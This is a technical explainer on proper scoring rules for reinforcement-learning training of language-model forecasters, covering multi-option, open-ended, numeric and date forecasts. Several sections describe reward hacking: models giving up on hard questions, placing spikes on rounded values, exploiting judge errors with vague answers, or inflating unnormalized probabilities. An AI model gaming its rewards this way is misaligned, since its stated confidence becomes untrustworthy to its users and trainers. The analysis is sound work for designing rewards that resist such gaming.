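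Choosing questions where the model and the crowd disagree has a stronger effect, because a large disagreement often means the model has made a mistake. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the crowd's errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the model's forecast is 0.8 and the crowd's is 0.5, the best estimate from those two numbers is 0.56. Training on such questions teaches the model to lower its high forecasts. This is useful for a trading agent, which acts only when its forecast differs from the market's. It makes the model too cautious for general use, because without the price the model cannot distinguish these questions from ones where the crowd would have agreed with 0.8.

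Selecting questions that the crowd got wrong is worse, because the selection depends on the outcome. Among events to which a crowd correctly assigns a probability of 0.8, the ones it "got wrong" are those that did not happen, so the best report for all of them is 0. Even if every question is included, counting the events that did not happen four times lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.5.

In a guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic says it expects to need harder questions as models improve. A developer can find them by choosing questions with market prices near 50 percent, but should mix in ordinary questions in the proportions the model will encounter in use. Alternatively, the developer can give the model the price during training. A filter based only on the price then doesn't change the model's honest report, because that report already takes the price into account.

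## Scoring several options and open-ended answers

Many forecasting questions have more than two possible answers. An election may have five candidates, and a question such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" may come with no list of options. The Brier reward and the log score both extend to lists of options. But when the model also writes the answer, a proper scoring rule applied to its confidence can reward it for choosing a bad answer.

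Suppose a question has several exclusive options and the model gives option k the probability pₖ. Let yₖ be 1 for the option that happens and 0 for the others. The two rules are

Brier reward = −Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

log score = ln(probability given to the option that happened).

Reporting probabilities pₖ when the true probabilities are qₖ lowers the average Brier reward by Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² and the average log score by Σ qₖ·ln(qₖ/pₖ). Both losses are zero only when pₖ = qₖ for every option. The Brier reward here uses Brier's original scale and runs from −2 to 0.

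The table gives the average scores of five reported forecasts for a central bank that has a 50 percent chance of cutting its interest rate, a 30 percent chance of holding it and a 20 percent chance of raising it. The last column uses a rule for ordered options, explained below.

| Report (cut, hold, raise) | Brier reward | Log score | Ranked probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | −0.620 | −1.030 | −0.410 |
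| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.640 | −1.082 | −0.420 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.640 | −1.077 | −0.430 |
| One third each | −0.667 | −1.099 | −0.456 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1.000 | −∞ | −0.700 |

The log score does not depend on how a forecast divides probability among the options that did not happen. If the bank cuts, reports of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score ln 0.5. The Brier reward is −0.42 for the first and −0.375 for the second, because it penalizes a large probability on any single wrong option.

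With either rule, the trainer should subtract the group's mean reward from each reward but not divide by the group's standard deviation, because dividing can move probability from one option to another.

### Options with an order

If the bank cuts rates, a forecaster who expected a hold was closer than one who expected a raise, but neither the Brier reward nor the log score gives credit for this. The ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969, does. For each boundary between neighboring options, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome falls below the boundary, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it did not, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares. Lower is better, so its negative can serve as a reward.

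Suppose the bank cuts. A report of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has running totals of 0.5 and 0.9, and the outcome has totals of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. A report of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) has totals of 0.5 and 0.6 and a penalty of 0.41. Both reports have a Brier penalty of 0.42.

Each boundary is a yes-or-no question with its own Brier penalty, so the sum of the penalties is strictly proper. In the table, shifting 10 percentage points from "raise" to "hold" adds 0.01 to the average penalty, and shifting them to "cut" adds 0.02. The rule suits rate decisions, vote-share bands and finishing positions. It makes no sense for a list of candidates, because reordering the names would change the score.

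### Probabilities that do not sum to one

Language models sometimes write probabilities that do not add up to 100 percent. Under the log score, a model could exploit this by giving every option 100 percent, which always scores ln 1 = 0, the best possible result. The trainer must therefore divide the probabilities by their total before scoring them. A report of (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) then earns the same score as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so training gives the model no reason to make its probabilities add up to 100 percent, and anyone who uses the forecasts must do the same division first.

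The Brier reward does not need this fix. It is a sum of separate yes-or-no penalties, one for each option. Each penalty is smallest on average when that option's probability is right, and the right probabilities add up to one.

If a forecast's probabilities still don't add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every option is safer under the Brier reward than dividing by the total, as long as no probability falls below zero. For example, a forecast of (0.6, 0.4, 0.3) totals 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each option lowers the penalty by 0.03 whichever option happens. Dividing by 1.3 gives about (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), which raises the penalty from 0.41 to 0.44 if the first option happens.

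### Rewarding a choice from a list

A model can also pick an option directly, and the trainer can read the probability it gave each option. Rewarding the model with 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one teaches it to put all its probability on the most likely option. *SanSi* (2026) describes a small change that prevents this by subtracting the model's probability for its pick from the reward.

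If the model picks option k with probability pₖ, the average policy gradient is

Σ pₖ·(yₖ − pₖ)·∇ ln pₖ = Σ (yₖ − pₖ)·∇pₖ,

which is the gradient of half the Brier reward. Centering multiplies it by (G − 1)/G, as before. In three runs, models trained this way had an ECE of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for models trained by supervised learning, with accuracy within about one point. The difference in calibration is small, but the method avoids having the model write out its probabilities.

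### One written answer with a confidence

When there is no list of options, the model usually writes its best answer and a confidence c that the answer is right. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let a be the chance that it is right.

If the reward is only the Brier term, −(c − z)², a model that reports its honest confidence earns −a(1 − a) on average. This is highest when a is 0 or 1, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a perfect score.

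Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the average to a − a(1 − a) = a², which is highest for the most likely answer. We get the same reward if we take a forecast that gives the written answer probability c and every other answer zero, score it with the Brier rule for several options, and add 1. Chandak and colleagues derive OpenForecaster's score this way.

The size of the bonus matters, as does the choice of rule. These are the average rewards for an honest confidence:

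| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the log term, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than the honest best guess when that guess is less than about 65 percent likely to be correct. With a doubled Brier term, the threshold is 50 percent.

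Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, g(c) the reward for a wrong one, and a the probability that the answer is right. Under any proper rule, the average reward of an honest report changes with slope f(a) − g(a) as a rises. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. The most likely answer is therefore always best if a right answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary. Correctness plus Brier just meets it, because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. The log term fails because a right answer given with zero confidence earns infinitely less than a wrong one. Even if confidence were limited to at least 0.001, a right answer would need a bonus of about 6.9.

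### Models that give up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards to see whether the loophole appears in practice. The table shows accuracy in percent. The modified version of HotpotQA removes two of the supplied passages at random, and DeepMath is a set of hard math problems.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | Original HotpotQA | DeepMath, medium |
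|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 | 39.4 |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 | 38.0 |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results fit the thresholds well. The doubled Brier term reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, and the log term reduced it more. Neither term did much harm on the original HotpotQA, where the model was usually right. A developer who tested only on easy questions could therefore miss the problem.

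Reducing the weight of the log term to about 0.19 kept accuracy close to that achieved by rewarding correctness alone. By the condition above, this weight is safe as long as the confidence stays between 1/203 and 202/203.

A reward can pass the test and still train a model poorly. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, which penalizes overconfidence heavily, reached only 22.6 percent on the medium DeepMath problems.

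### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced training with the correctness-plus-Brier reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and called it RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question needs two passages to answer, and they removed none, one or both so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence in the answer. Training used groups of 32 responses, centered rewards and no KL penalty.

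The first two columns of results are for HotpotQA, and the last two are averages over six other datasets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
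| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier only, applied to the analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. On unfamiliar questions it halved the calibration error, but the remaining ECE of 0.21 is too high to rely on the stated confidence. On mathematics, RLCR had nearly the same accuracy as correctness-only training (72.7 versus 72.9 percent) and a lower ECE (0.10 versus 0.26).

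The benefit also varies with the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after correctness-only training.

Part of the improvement comes from writing about uncertainty before stating a number. When the trained model skipped that analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

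### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues applied this kind of reward to forecasting world events. They started with about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, and another checked them, picked the best and rewrote any that gave away the answer. This process kept 7 percent of the 745,000 candidate questions. The team left out questions with numeric answers, for which near misses should earn some credit.

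More than 40 percent of the selected questions originally contained the answer, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model's forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions with only the giveaways removed improved the forecasts, but training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved them more. The paper's 2026 conference version is titled *Curating the Future*.

They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions. The reward they call the "Brier score" already includes the correctness bonus and is identical to the RLCR reward.

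| Name in the paper | Average reward for an honest confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a | Poor calibration, with a score below that of always stating zero confidence |
| Brier score | a² | Better calibration but a smaller gain in accuracy, with "Unknown" in about 40% of responses |
| Accuracy + Brier score | a + a² | Highest accuracy, an equal Brier score and "Unknown" in about 4% of responses |

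At the rule's optimum, any guess scores better than giving up, so the optimum does not explain the "Unknown" answers. But under RLCR, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, compared with 0 for "Unknown". Counting correctness twice raises the guess's average reward to 0.0525, or 21 times as much. The noise also grows, so the signal-to-noise ratio only doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22. The larger reward still pushes much more strongly toward guessing, and honest confidence remains optimal because the extra bonus does not depend on the stated confidence c.

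*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) identifies the same weakness in agents that use tools. Under RLCR, the worst reward for a right answer equals the best reward for a wrong one. The paper proposes either cutting the weight of the Brier term to one third or guaranteeing right answers a reward of at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0. OpenForecaster's combined reward also satisfies these bounds.

The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, trained on the full set of generated questions plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On 302 later questions from other news outlets, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times its size. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better than OpenForecaster-8B on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

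That difference fits an earlier comparison of training formats. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised Qwen3-8B's validation accuracy from 19.3 to 22.4 percent and its score on the scale above from −0.009 to 0.086. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score only to 0.004. Open-ended training did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and an even mix of the two formats was the best compromise. Training can also make related probabilities less consistent. On a test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, the average violation rose from 0.043 to 0.063, although violations fell overall across ten consistency tests.

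### Scoring an answer the model cannot change

The log score is safe if training cannot affect which answer the model gives. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first, then trained only the confidence that followed. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose from 59 to 86 percent. Accuracy stayed at 63 percent.

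The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to a set of commonsense questions, where it stayed near 0.29. This approach cannot improve the model's answers, so it suits a model that already answers as well as it can. In the RLCR comparison, a similar restriction with the Brier term gave weaker calibration than training answers and confidence together.

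An earlier use of a proper score avoids the problem differently. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs containing phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". A simulated reader used each paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward was the log of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. A deliberately wrong paragraph earns less because it misleads the reader. The trained model was better calibrated than models tuned for factual accuracy and about as accurate.

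### Several written answers

A single answer leaves out the model's probabilities for the alternatives. If three answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the Brier rule for several options, plus 1, gives an average of 0.25 for naming only the first and 0.38 for naming all three, each with its honest probability. The answers must be distinct, because if the code scored each one separately, a model could name the most likely answer twice with slightly different spellings and receive 0.25 each time.

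*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. For questions with one correct answer, the confidences could total at most one, so the model could leave some probability for answers it had not given.

On medical cases where several diagnoses could be right, this method reduced the error in the model's confidence that its list contained at least one right diagnosis to 0.02, compared with 0.13 when training rewarded only correctness. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for single-answer training.

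On HotpotQA questions with missing passages, the list contained the right answer only 27 percent of the time, but the model's confidences still tended to add up to one. ECE for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give a single answer. The reward does penalize such overconfidence. If the true chances were 0.12, 0.09 and 0.06, stating 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would lower the reward by about 0.06 on average. But, as Wang and colleagues point out for single answers, reinforcement learning can learn only from confidence values that the model samples. Requiring a probability for "none of these" might help, since the total could then be one without overstating the chances of the listed answers.

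### When the judge makes mistakes

Open-ended answers, unlike yes-or-no outcomes, have to be matched to a reference answer. Exact matching would treat "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" and "Geoffrey Hinton" as different answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference, but this rule would accept "Bank of Japan" when the answer was "Bank of England". Chandak and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge during training. It agreed with the larger judge they used for testing on about 97 percent of responses. In manual checks, the judgments were accurate at least 95 percent of the time.

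Suppose a judge rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. An answer with a chance a of being right then has a chance

a′ = f + (1 − m − f)·a

of being marked right. A proper rule favors stating a′ instead of a. With both error rates at 5 percent, the best confidence is 86 percent for an answer that is 90 percent likely and 14 percent for one that is 10 percent likely. The likeliest answer remains the best choice, since a′ rises with a.

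If the trainer knows the error rates, it can correct this bias. When z is 0 or 1, the RLCR reward simplifies to 2cz − c², which is linear in z. Replacing z with (mark − f)/(1 − m − f), where the mark is 1 or 0, therefore gives the correct reward on average. If both error rates are 5 percent, an accepted answer counts as about 1.06 and a rejected one as about −0.06.

Judging errors that depend on an answer's wording are more dangerous, because the model can learn to trigger them. Suppose the best specific answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, but the judge accepts a vague one, such as "a member of the ruling party", 80 percent of the time. Under RLCR the specific answer earns 0.25 on average and the vague one 0.64, so training favors giving the vague answer with 80 percent confidence. The model would then look perfectly calibrated in any test that used the same judge. Testing with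 a different judge, as Chandak and colleagues did, reduces the risk of missing this problem, but two language models can share a weakness, so someone should also read a sample of the accepted answers.

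## Scoring numbers, dates and whole distributions

The answer to a forecasting question can also be a number or a date, such as next year's inflation rate or the day a treaty takes effect. Rewarding a single number for being close gives credit for near misses but says nothing about uncertainty, since the best single number is the mean of the distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. To learn honest uncertainty, the model has to state a distribution, which it can do in several ways:

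| What the model states | Matching penalty |
|---|---|
| Quantiles, such as a value with a 90 percent chance of exceeding the outcome | Pinball loss |
| An interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome | Interval score |
| Probabilities for ordered bins | Ranked probability score |
| Parameters of a mixture, such as two bell curves and their weights | Negative log density, or CRPS |
| Many sampled values | CRPS |

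CRPS is the continuous ranked probability score. Lower is better for all of these, so the reward is the negative of the penalty.

### Quantiles and intervals

Suppose the model states x as the value that the outcome has a chance τ of falling below. The pinball loss for outcome y is τ(y − x) if the outcome is higher than x and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is lower. With τ = 0.9, a report that is too low by 1 costs 0.9, and one that is too high by 1 costs 0.1. Raising x changes the average loss with slope

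(1 − τ)·P(y < x) − τ·P(y > x) = P(y < x) − τ,

which is zero when x is the correct quantile. A model that states several quantiles receives the sum of their losses. If it writes them in the wrong order, sorting them never raises the total, whatever the outcome.

An interval from l to u with a stated chance of 1 − α of containing the outcome has the penalty

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or 0 if it is inside).

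For an 80 percent interval from 2 to 4, the penalty is 2 if the outcome is 3 and 12 if it is 5. The penalty equals the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so the 10th and 90th percentiles minimize the expected penalty.

A reward for coverage alone would fail because, as *CLEAR* (2025) points out, an infinitely wide interval always contains the outcome. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses the interval score to test language models on estimation questions. It suggests that a model draws on only part of its own distribution for each query, which would make its intervals too narrow and shift them between queries.

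### CRPS as a sum of Brier scores

Quantiles and intervals test only a few points of a distribution. CRPS tests all of it. For every threshold z, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the outcome is at or below z, and the outcome settles that yes-or-no question. CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise.

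Suppose inflation has a 20 percent chance of being 2 percent, a 50 percent chance of being 3 percent and a 30 percent chance of being 4 percent. The honest forecast's cumulative probability F is 0.2 between 2 and 3, and 0.7 between 3 and 4. If inflation turns out to be 4 percent, it is above every threshold in both ranges, so CRPS is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53.

| Forecast for 2, 3 and 4 percent | CRPS if 2 | CRPS if 3 | CRPS if 4 | Average |
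|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 (honest) | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.370 |
| One third each | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.389 |
| Certain of 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its CRPS is the absolute error. If outcomes follow the distribution G, the expected CRPS of a forecast F is higher than that of G by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz (Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules*). When both distributions have finite means, this difference is zero only if F and G are the same.

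The ranked probability score counts every bin boundary equally. Weighting each term by the width of its bin makes the score approximate CRPS, and the choice of weighting matters when the widths differ. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) evaluates rainfall forecasts with ten bins. With width weighting, the widest bin, from 64 to 128 millimeters, counts 256 times as much as the narrowest.

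*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) samples a few thresholds instead of using all of them, and divides each term by the probability of having sampled it, which gives the correct CRPS on average. In the example, a fair coin could choose between the 2.5 and 3.5 percent thresholds. If inflation is 4 percent, the honest forecast's weighted penalty is 0.08 at the first threshold or 0.98 at the second, which averages 0.53.

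Training on yes-or-no questions about whether a number will exceed a threshold is therefore a form of CRPS training, as long as the thresholds are chosen independently of the outcome. If a question writer always picked thresholds just below the published figure, every question would resolve yes, and answering 100 percent every time would maximize the Brier reward.

### Log density and spikes on round numbers

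When a forecast is a smooth probability density, the reward can be the log of that density at the outcome. This is the continuous version of the log score, and it is strictly proper for quantities that can take any value. But published figures are rounded, so a model can raise its expected reward without limit by putting ever narrower and taller spikes on possible rounded values.

Suppose a statistics agency publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place, and the model forecasts a bell curve centered on 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the rate is 4.2, the density is about 2 and the log score is 0.69. The model could instead gather the probability around each tenth into a spike 0.001 wide. Every spike is 100 times as tall as the original curve at that point, so the score rises by 4.6 whatever the rate is. Making the spikes ten times narrower adds another 2.3, but neither change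 makes the forecast more useful.

The incentive exists even when outcomes are rarely round numbers. Moving 1 percent of the probability into a spike one millionth wide lowers the score by 0.01 if the outcome falls elsewhere and raises it by about 8.5 if the outcome lands in the spike. The spike therefore raises the expected score if that exact number has more than about a 1-in-850 chance. In a group of rollouts, a single hit would also dominate the update.

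The cleanest fix is to score the probability of the whole rounding interval. The bell curve assigns 19.7 percent probability to rates between 4.15 and 4.25, for a log score of −1.62. Narrowing a spike inside that interval no longer changes the score. Setting a minimum width for each mixture component reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. CRPS barely changes when probability moves by less than a tenth of a point, so it offers almost no reward for spikes.

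### Scores computed from a few samples

CRPS has a second form that needs only samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term penalizes distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In the inflation example with an outcome of 4, it gives 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53 again.

With K sampled values, the obvious estimate of the second term averages the distance over all K² pairs. But K of those pairs compare a value with itself and have a distance of zero, so the estimate is too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Too little credit for spread makes a narrow forecast optimal. Working threshold by threshold, the best distribution turns out to be the true one with a share of 1/(2K) cut off each end:

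| Samples | Cut from each end | Best report for a 70 percent event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 72.9% |
| 12 | 4.2% | 71.8% |

Averaging over the K(K − 1) pairs of different values removes the bias. Weather forecasters call the result fair CRPS, and *Swift* (2025) trains a weather model with it.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncorrected form to train language models, in a method called Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR). Each of 12 rollouts gives one number, and together they form the forecast. A rollout's reward is how much its number improves the group's CRPS. If the outcome is 5 and three rollouts give 3, 4 and 8, the 3 gets 0.11 and the other two get 0.36 each. The 8 gets as much as the 4 because it is the only value above the outcome. A squared-error reward would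 rank the 8 last.

They acknowledge the (K − 1)/K bias. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes it slightly worse, because each number also affects the rewards of the other rollouts. The factor becomes (K − 2)/(K − 1), which cuts 4.5 percent from each end with 12 rollouts. Giving rollout k the reward

−|xₖ − y| + (sum of its distances to the other values)/(K − 2)

and then centering removes the bias exactly.

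The correction is only for independent draws. If one response contains a list of values, the model chooses them together and can exploit the fair formula. With two values, fair CRPS is zero, a perfect score, whenever the outcome lies between them, so the model would do best by writing two numbers very far apart. The uncorrected formula is right for a written list. Under it, the best two values are the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the best four are the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th.

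### Questions in different units

CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. A normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an average CRPS of about 0.56σ when outcomes follow that distribution. The average is therefore about 42,000 for a forecast of monthly job growth with a standard deviation of 75,000 jobs, but 0.11 for the unemployment forecast above. With centered rewards, almost all of the update would come from the job growth forecast. Expressing job growth in thousands would cut its influence by a factor of 1,000 without changing the question.

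Dividing CRPS by a scale fixed before the outcome is known solves this, because dividing by a positive constant does not change which report is best. The scale could be the typical past change in the series over a period of the same length. For positive quantities, scoring the logarithm of the number is also proper, and it makes a given percentage error count about equally at every size.

Dividing CRPS by the outcome looks similar but makes the score improper. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 10 or 100, and the model gives 10 a probability of p. CRPS is 90(1 − p)² if the outcome is 10 and 90p² if it is 100. Dividing by the outcome turns these into 9(1 − p)² and 0.9p², and their average is lowest at p = 10/11, so the model scores best by reporting 10/11 for the smaller number instead of the true probability of 1/2. Percentage errors, which are often used to compare forecasts across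 units, have the same flaw.

Dividing the score by the model's own stated spread is worse, because it rewards the model for overstating its uncertainty. For a bell curve, an honest forecast would average 0.56, but the average would fall towards 0.23 (lower is better) as the stated spread grew without limit.

DAR handles units by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Dividing this way is acceptable when each question has one fixed answer, but for uncertain events it reweights the possible outcomes, as it does for yes-or-no questions.

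The scaled CRPS, which the statisticians David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed, uses the stated spread safely. Let D be the average distance between two draws from the forecast. The score, where higher is better, is

−E|X − y|/D − ½·ln D.

The logarithm penalizes an inflated spread. If D* is the average distance between two outcomes drawn from the true distribution, E|X − y| averages at least (D + D*)/2. The expected score is therefore at most −½ − D*/(2D) − ½·ln D. This bound is highest at D = D*, and only forecasting the true distribution reaches that maximum.

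The scaled CRPS is meant to penalize the same relative mistake equally at any scale. The penalty for stating twice the correct standard deviation is 0.137 on both the job and unemployment questions, while under plain CRPS it is about 6,900 on the first and 0.018 on the second. Changing units only adds a constant to the score, which centering removes. When D is close to zero, the penalty for a confident miss is enormous, so the scaled CRPS needs a minimum spread, just as the log score needs a limit on reports.

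### Dates and deadlines

A distribution over dates gives the probability that an event will happen by any given deadline. The forecaster in Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines outputs such a distribution as a mixture of scenarios, but its Brier reward scores only the probability for the deadline in the question.

Suppose two forecasts both give an event a 60 percent chance of happening within four weeks. The early forecast has cumulative probabilities of 50, 55, 58 and 60 percent at the end of each week, and the late one has 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent.

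| Outcome | One deadline, either forecast | Four deadlines, early forecast | Four deadlines, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens in week 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 2.51 |
| Happens in week 4 | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Does not happen by week 4 | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.41 |

Scoring at a single deadline cannot distinguish the two forecasts. Summing the Brier scores over all four deadlines, which amounts to CRPS over time, rewards the forecast with better timing. This requires no new events, only the date of each event. But the four scores depend on the same outcome, so they reduce noise much less than four separate events would. Drawing one deadline at random after the model has stated its curve would also reward better timing on average. But in Mantic's questions the deadline is visible, so the model can first choose a probability for that date and then give any curve that passes through it.

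Leaving out events that have not happened yet can bias a model's forecasts. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening each month, it has a 48.8 percent chance of happening within three months. A training set that drops the events still pending after three months would teach the model to forecast 100 percent for that deadline. The trainer can keep the pending events and score only the deadlines that have passed.

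The log score has an equivalent for forecasts of when an event will happen, which *SurvCF(t)* (2026) uses to predict machine failures. The model outputs a hazard for each period, the chance that the event happens in that period if it has not happened earlier. With a monthly hazard of 20 percent, an event in the third month scores ln(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) = −2.06, and one that has not happened after three months scores ln(0.8³) = −0.67.

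Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, trained a language model to predict patients' risks over time by copying the predictions of the Cox model, a standard statistical model. Its forecasts ranked patients competitively and were well calibrated on three medical datasets. Copying avoids the noise of single outcomes, but it doesn't reward the language model for correcting the Cox model's mistakes.

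### Training experiments so far

No published experiment appears to have used CRPS, pinball loss or an interval score as the reinforcement learning reward for training a language model to forecast real future events. The two closest studies are about predicting properties of computer programs and molecules.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict how long GPU programs take to run, how much memory Python programs use, and three chemical properties of molecules. They compared DAR with supervised training and with a squared-error reward. The table gives CRPS, normalized within each task.

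| Task | Supervised | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU running time | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Python memory | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

DAR beat the squared-error reward on every task. On some tasks, the squared-error reward made the rollouts nearly identical, as the theory predicts. When the model predicted program running times, the standard deviation of its answers was 0.001 milliseconds with the squared-error reward, 0.005 with DAR and 0.014 with supervised training. DAR's running-time forecasts were too narrow for a few difficult programs, but it slightly outscored supervised training with the worst 2 percent of cases excluded.

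After Park and colleagues rescaled each model's spread, 90 percent intervals missed their intended coverage by 3 percentage points with DAR, 15 with supervised training and 42 with the squared-error reward. Because of the rescaling, these figures do not measure the calibration of the raw forecasts.

DAR's averaged predictions were also more accurate. Their rank correlation with actual running times was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the squared-error reward. With four rollouts instead of 12, the correlation fell to 0.59. The larger sample-size bias in small groups could explain this drop, but small groups also make updates noisier. Replacing CRPS with a log-likelihood reward in the same scheme gave 0.63. Much of the gain may therefore come from scoring the rollouts together rather than from using CRPS in particular.

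These tasks differ from forecasting a quantity such as inflation, which would remain uncertain even for a perfect forecaster. A molecule has one solubility, so the ideal prediction is a single number, and any spread reflects only the model's uncertainty.

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, had GPT-OSS-20B state a whole distribution in each response, giving probabilities for eight ordered bins of how much faster a new GPU program would run than a reference program. All three rewards included a point for naming the right bin, and two added a scoring rule. The table shows the change from the untrained model. "Speedup recovered" measures how close a search comes to the fastest program when it tests only the model's top-ranked candidates.

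| Reward | Speedup recovered, percentage points | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −1.29 | −0.031 |
| Correct bin + ranked probability score | −1.05 | −0.025 |
| Correct bin + Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 |

Khan and colleagues call the middle reward CRPS. They expected it to rank programs better than the Brier reward because it gives credit for near misses, but it ranked them worse. However, the differences in speedup are small, and repeated sampling from the untrained model alone gave a standard deviation of 3.85 points. The Brier reward's improvement in ECE, from a starting value of 0.441, is more convincing, though it comes from one training run.

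The two scoring terms also differed in strength. Suppose the true probabilities of three neighboring bins are 30, 40 and 30 percent. Compared with reporting those probabilities, claiming certainty in the middle bin lowers the expected reward by 0.27 under Khan and colleagues' Brier term but by only 0.026 under their CRPS term, because they divided the CRPS by seven and it penalizes near misses lightly. The CRPS term therefore gave about a tenth of the incentive to report uncertainty honestly, while the one-point bonus stayed the same. A fair comparison would need to match the strengths of the two terms first.

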